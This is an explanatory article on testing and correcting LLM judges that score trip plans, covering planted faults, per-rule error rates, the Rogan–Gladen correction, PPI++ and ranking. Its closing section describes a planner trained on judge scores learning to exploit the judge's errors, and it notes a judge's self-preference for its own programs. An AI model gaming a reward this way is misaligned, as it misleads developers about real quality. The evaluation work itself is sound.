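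A validator can confirm that each altered plan has exactly one fault. But the judge usually doesn't need to check rules that a validator can check, so the most useful planted faults break rules that only the judge will check. If a rule requires a quiet lunch venue, for example, the developer could replace "a garden café" in the description with "a bar with live music at noon" and have two people confirm that the new venue breaks the rule.

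The set also needs valid plans, or a judge that rejected everything would get a perfect result. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) sorts the reasons models give for rejecting correct programs, which include misreading a requirement, assuming a stricter input format and seeing a boundary error where there is none. The valid plans should be likely to cause similar mistakes, such as a plan that ends the visit to C at exactly 15:00 or one with an extra field that the rules allow.

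The developer should start from many valid plans and vary the size of each fault, because the judge might notice a trip that is 15 minutes too short but miss one that is 2 minutes too short. Some faults should also make the plan more attractive, such as deleting the visit to C so that the day ends at 12:30.

### Measuring the errors for each rule

For each rule, the developer then calculates the false-pass rate and the false-fail rate, which is the share of satisfied cases that the judge marks as broken. Both rates should use the verdict on the rule, not on the whole plan. If the judge rejects the plan with the short drive because it marks lunch as too short, the overall verdict is right by luck, but the judge has made a false pass on travel and a false fail on lunch.

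A small sample can make a judge look more reliable than it is. If the judge catches all 20 planted travel faults, its true false-pass rate could still be as high as 14%. It would have to catch all of about 300 faults to show that the rate is below 1%.

*Models Recall What They Violate* shows why each type of rule needs its own figures and why simple agreement is not enough. It compared a judge's verdicts on written proposals with the results of code. Agreement was lowest for budgets (89.6%) and highest for durations (98.0%), but budgets had the highest *Cohen's kappa* (0.61), which measures agreement beyond chance. Kappa was 0.00 for numeric ranges and physical quantities, so the judge agreed with the code no more often than chance would predict.

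Planted faults may also differ from the ones a planner makes. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge in a working system where AI agents handled transactions over several turns. The judge detected only about a fifth of the known patterns of failure. The paper concludes that a near-zero failure rate from such a judge is almost no evidence of the true rate. A judge that misses some kinds of fault entirely will not report those faults, however common they are. If it caught a fifth of every kind instead, a large batch with no reported failures would still be reassuring. To find the kinds a judge misses, a person has to read a random sample of the plans it passed.

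### Correcting a pass rate

The error rates can also correct a judge's pass rate for a whole batch. *Sensitivity* is the share of valid plans that the judge passes, and *specificity* is the share of invalid plans that it rejects. Suppose a judge passes 95% of valid plans and 30% of invalid ones, so its sensitivity is 0.95 and its specificity is 0.70. If 40 plans in a batch of 100 are valid, it will pass 38 of them, plus 18 of the 60 invalid plans, and report a pass rate of 56%. In general:

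observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives:

true pass rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.56 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.26 / 0.65 = 0.40. The formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges.

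An imperfect judge can overstate or understate the share of valid plans. The judge in the example overstates it when the true share is below about 86% and understates it when the true share is higher. A planner with 40% valid plans appears to have 56%, and one with 90% appears to have 88.5%, so the real gap of 50 points looks like 32.5.

### Assumptions and uncertainty

The correction assumes that the labels are right and that the judge's error rates are the same for the labelled plans and the new batch. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also requires the two samples to be independent. The share of valid plans can differ between them, so half of the labelled plans can be valid even if that isn't true of the new batch.

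The invalid plans in the test set should have a mix of faults similar to that in the real batch. Suppose the judge misses 50% of travel faults and 10% of order faults. A test set with equal numbers of each gives a false-pass rate of 30%. If 90% of the invalid plans in the real batch have travel faults and the rest have order faults, the rate there is 46%. If 40% of the plans in the batch are valid, the judge would pass about 66% of them all, and the formula would estimate that 55% are valid. The developer can avoid this error by estimating how common each fault is in the real batch and weighting the error rates to match.

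The error rates are themselves estimates. This table shows the approximate 95% interval for the corrected 40% if the judge scores a batch of 1,000 plans.

| Labelled plans | Interval for the true pass rate |
|---|---|
| 20 valid, 20 invalid | 20–60% |
| 50 valid, 50 invalid | 27–53% |
| 200 valid, 200 invalid | 32–48% |
| 1,000 valid, 1,000 invalid | 35–45% |

Most of the uncertainty comes from the false-pass rate, so labelling more invalid plans helps most. With 100 labels, using about 75 for invalid plans would narrow the interval from ±13 points to ±12. Lee and colleagues recommend first labelling about ten valid and ten invalid plans, then using the results to decide how to split the remaining labels.

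In one example, about 200 labelled answers narrow the interval to less than 10 points. This case is unusually favourable because the corrected rate is zero and the interval can't extend below zero.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction on 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers of scientific papers. A model decided whether the two items in each pair were similar. On labelled pairs, it recognised 61 of 70 similar ones and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The study calculated the interval by resampling both the reviewed papers and these error rates 10,000 times. The labelled set had no pairs in which both reviewers were human, and the study acknowledges that it didn't test whether the same error rates apply to such pairs.

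### When the correction fails

The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, measures how well the judge separates valid plans from invalid ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes both kinds equally often. As it approaches 0, small errors in the other figures produce large errors in the result, and at 0 the formula is undefined.

Comparing planners is riskier still, because the judge may be better at finding one planner's faults than another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this with answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions. In biology, the denominator was 0.09 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's with Mistral Large as the judge, and 0.18 and 0.53 with Gemma 4 31B as the judge. In one biology comparison, using the same judge error rates for both models made the more accurate model appear clearly worse.

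Self-preference can cause the same problem. In the LiveCodeBench test, GPT-5 missed a far larger share of the failures in its own programs than in programs by unrelated models, so a single false-pass rate could not correct its scores for both.

The solution is to label plans from every planner in the comparison. Fiedler had better results with another method, PPI++, which starts from the labelled sample:

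true pass rate = expert pass rate in the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate in the batch − judge's pass rate in the sample)

The method chooses the weight λ to minimise the estimate's uncertainty, so a judge whose scores add little information to the experts' labels has little effect on the estimate. In Fiedler's simulations, the method's intervals contained the true difference about as often as they should, even with weak judges. But the labelled plans have to be typical of the planner's real output, so plans with planted faults are unsuitable.

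### Ranking planners

A judge can be wrong about many individual plans and still rank planners correctly. Suppose experts prefer planner X's plan on 70% of requests, and a judge matches their choice 60% of the time, whichever planner the experts prefer. The judge will pick X's plan on 54% of requests (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4), which is enough to identify the better planner over 1,000 requests.

TripScore provides some evidence of this. Qu and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's plans with those of four versions of Qwen3-14B, one untrained and three trained in different ways. They used only requests for which both plans were feasible, and they counted expert choices only when they were unanimous. On requests with listed options, experts preferred GPT-5.4's plan to the untrained version's 70% of the time, and to the trained versions' 55%, 50% and 48%. TripScore's figures were 73%, 59%, 52% and 46%,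 which put the four versions in the same order.

Those were versions of a single model, so the test would not reveal a bias towards one model family. To justify a ranking, a developer needs experts to compare plans from every planner, and must separately compare how often each planner produces a valid plan.

### Rejecting single plans

For a dispatcher deciding whether to send out today's plan, average agreement matters less than the chance that a passed plan is invalid. In the example, 18 of the 56 plans the judge passed (32%) are invalid. With the same judge error rates, that share would fall to about 3% if 90% of the planner's plans were valid.

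This use requires the judge's false-pass and false-fail rates for each rule, measured on enough plans to give narrow confidence intervals, and an estimate of how often the planner breaks each rule. The acceptable error rate depends on the harm an error would cause. A dispatcher might tolerate a judge that misses 5% of noisy lunch venues, but not one that misses 5% of visits scheduled before the gas is off.

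### Supplying a training reward

Training a planner is the most demanding use of a judge because the planner changes in response to the judge's scores. If the judge overrates plans that mention a famous landmark, training will produce more plans that mention one. This is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. Testing the judge on the old planner's plans can't reveal errors that appear only when it scores the new planner's plans.

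For this reason, Qu and colleagues left TripScore's model-given scores out of the training reward and used only the parts that code calculates. This also made training faster. The trained Qwen3-14B averaged 2.42 on feasible plans for requests in users' own words, compared with 2.43 for GPT-5.4. It scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on the criteria scored by code and slightly lower on those scored by a model. The experiment didn't include a planner trained on the model-given scores, so it doesn't show whether one would have learned to exploit them.

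The coded criteria were enough for training but not for evaluation. On requests in users' own words, ranking the planners by these criteria alone produced an order almost unrelated to the ranking by full score (Kendall's tau of −0.07). A judge can therefore be useful for evaluation even if its scores aren't used in training.

A developer who uses a judge's scores as a reward should repeat the planted-fault test on plans from the trained planner, and have experts compare plans from before and after training. If the judge's scores rise but the experts see no improvement, the planner has probably learned to exploit the judge's errors. Developers can also check how often users accept the plans. In Qu and colleagues' travel service, users accepted 16.1% of the trained model's itineraries, compared with 7.4% for the commercial model it replaced.
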